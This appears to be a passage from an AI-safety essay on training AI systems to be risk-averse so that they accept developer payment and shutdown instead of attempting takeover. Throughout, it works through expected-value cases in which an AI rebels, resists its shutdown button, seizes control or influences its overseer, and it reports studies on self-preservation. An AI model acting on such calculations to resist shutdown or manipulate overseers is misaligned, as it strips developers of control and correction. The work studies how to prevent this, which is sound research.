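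0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.2. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394, which amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day at a 10% discount rate. A risk-neutral AI would want a promise of 98% of everything it could seize. If the risk-averse AI were 90% sure of payment, $82 would be enough. But if it thinks that rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay, no sum is enough, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful systems.

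The warehouse robot had the opposite incentive because blocking its button always worked, while leaving the button alone sometimes led to the worst outcome. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, an agent that resists is more likely to end up with nothing. Risk aversion pushes an agent away from whichever option has the worse tail of outcomes, so it can discourage a robot from disabling its switch if the robot might damage itself in the attempt.

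Their scheme could itself create an incentive to resist shutdown, although they do not discuss this case. They count future wages as part of the AI's wealth. If wages stop when a developer switches the AI off, the AI loses all of that future income, so an unpenalized attempt to prevent shutdown can only help it. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep paying after the shutdown, perhaps into a fund for purposes the AI has chosen, or offer a lump sum for accepting it.

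### Why CVaR would not do the same job

The proposal concerns an AI's attitude to risk in the wealth it can spend, while the tail-focused learners are sensitive to risk in the reward from a training episode. Thornley and MacAskill describe a training method in which the two attitudes differ. They would pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning and set the payments so that its utility rises in step with its reward. The algorithm still maximises expected return, so it is risk-neutral in reward while it trains the AI to be risk-averse in money. The theorems about risk-neutral learners and interruption would also apply to this training.

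It follows from the definition of CVaR that applying it to wealth would also change how the offer of payment works. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is $0 whether the AI rebels or cooperates, so no payment gives it a reason to cooperate. At α = 0.6, the worst 60% of outcomes include some successful rebellions, and the developers would have to promise about 91% of what the AI could seize. More reliable payment solves the problem at α = 0.1. If the AI is 95% sure that its developers will pay, one cent is enough at any α above 0.05 and up to 0.5.

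Thornley and MacAskill prefer their function partly because an AI with it would make the same choices however rich it became. By contrast, a learner that optimizes the CVaR of a whole episode can become risk-neutral after a costly interruption. Thornley and MacAskill also consider the objection that a clever AI would, on reflection, stop preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. They reply that the AI's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody could exploit it with a series of trades that each look good but together lose it money. They reject rank-dependent utility, which weights outcomes by how they rank, because it lacks this protection. Static CVaR is a special case, so their objection applies to it too.

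A drawback of satisfying these axioms is that the proposed AI can't escape Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons the way static CVaR does.

### Catastrophes and unpredictable futures

An agent that strongly dislikes bad outcomes might seize control to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill respond to this concern with an example in which the AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. There is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful takeover prevents it. Rebelling would lower the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating would leave it at 20%, but a cooperating AI receives its payment in 51% of the catastrophes and can spend it on 394 blue paperclips. If the AI cooperates, the chance of a catastrophe in which it receives no payment is therefore only 9.8%.

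With the exponential function, 394 blue paperclips reduce the disutility of a catastrophe of any size by about 98%. The catastrophe then counts for very little, so the AI cooperates.

This reassurance does not hold for CVaR. At α = 0.2, rebelling scores −1,000 in the same example and cooperating scores about −1,799, so a CVaR agent would attempt the takeover. Even for the exponential function, it holds only if the AI can use its payment in the worlds where the catastrophe happens, which it can't do if the catastrophe is its own deletion.

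Thornley and MacAskill see a related problem with obedience. An AI that is 90% sure it could use its payment during a catastrophe would follow instructions that raise the probability of catastrophe up to about tenfold. If that probability is already tiny, an instruction might raise it a thousandfold, and the AI would follow it only if it were more than 99.9% sure it could use the payment. They therefore advise companies against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

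They also consider whether an AI might take over to make the future more predictable. Even small payments can have large, unpredictable effects on the distant future, which an AI in control could suppress. They add the same random disturbance to every outcome except successful takeover. When a takeover is worth 1,000 paperclips, the necessary payment rises only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips, however large the disturbance.

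That result assumes that the future is as unpredictable after a failed rebellion as it is after cooperation. If it were somewhat more predictable after a failed rebellion, no payment might be enough when disturbances are large and trust in the developers is only 51%. Greater trust would restore a wide margin, so for both worries, paying reliably matters more than paying a lot.

### Training on small gambles

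Developers can't offer an AI astronomically large prizes during training, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, in which a "Cooperate" option gives a better chance of a smaller prize.

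| Training method | Chooses "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse choices | 70% |
| Worked examples, some with equally good options | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The low starting point fits the finding that Qwen3 8B is close to risk-neutral. It is impressive that the effect carried over this much from such small prizes, and it also appeared in four other models. But Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues say it is not yet consistent enough to rely on. A model that turns down each opportunity to rebel 70% of the time would turn down all of ten independent opportunities less than 3% of the time. The choices are also hypothetical, with the probabilities written out, whereas an agent deciding whether to resist shutdown has to estimate them itself.

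Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote a description of a character who is "risk-averse, not timid" and gave it to a frozen copy of each model. They then trained the model, without showing it the description, to answer as that copy would.

On questions in new formats, such as those with words like "likely" instead of numbers, their best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark's own questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. When the questions had no list of options, those models often reused their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. On two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better, and one character-trained Gemma became too cautious.

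Dhoot and colleagues also gave their models questionnaires about survival instinct and seeking power. The only side effect they describe as consistent across all four models is a stronger preference for immediate reward. This would complicate any later test of shutdown, because an agent that cares less about the future also loses less from being switched off. Questionnaires are also weak evidence about behaviour. In the self-preservation cases of Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents' statements matched their actions only 43% of the time.

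### Fine-tuning on the worst outcomes

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, to improve a model's responses to difficult prompts. On the prompts with the lowest rewards, the resulting model had a higher average reward than all the alternatives. The worst cases in this work were difficult prompts rather than interrupted tasks, so the model had no opportunity to resist shutdown.

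That could change if developers used a tail-focused objective to train agents on long tasks. Çağatan and Zhao's method compares complete attempts at the same task, in groups of four. If an operator stopped one attempt early and it scored lowest in its group, an agent trained only on the worst quarter would learn from that attempt alone. The analysis of learning from whole episodes would then apply, including the incentive to avoid interruptions. But if operators stopped only 1% of attempts, 96% of the groups would contain no stopped attempt, so the agent might learn little about interruptions.

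Nobody appears to have published a test of how a language model trained on its worst outcomes responds to shutdown. There also seems to be no behavioural test of whether the training that Thornley and MacAskill propose makes a model accept shutdown.

The existing overseer prompt by Cullen and colleagues would be enough for a first experiment. In it, influencing the overseer gives slightly more coins on average but a lower minimum. An AI with β = 0.01 should influence the overseer if a coin is worth $1, because it values that option at $24.0 and leaving the overseer alone at $23.2. If a coin is worth $10, the values are $190 and $220, so it should leave the overseer alone.

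Changing the value of a coin would not affect the choice of a risk-neutral or CVaR agent. An experimenter could run both versions on Qwen3-8B before and after each kind of training. If the model's choices changed with the price as predicted, that would be evidence that its attitude to risk affects how it responds to shutdown.
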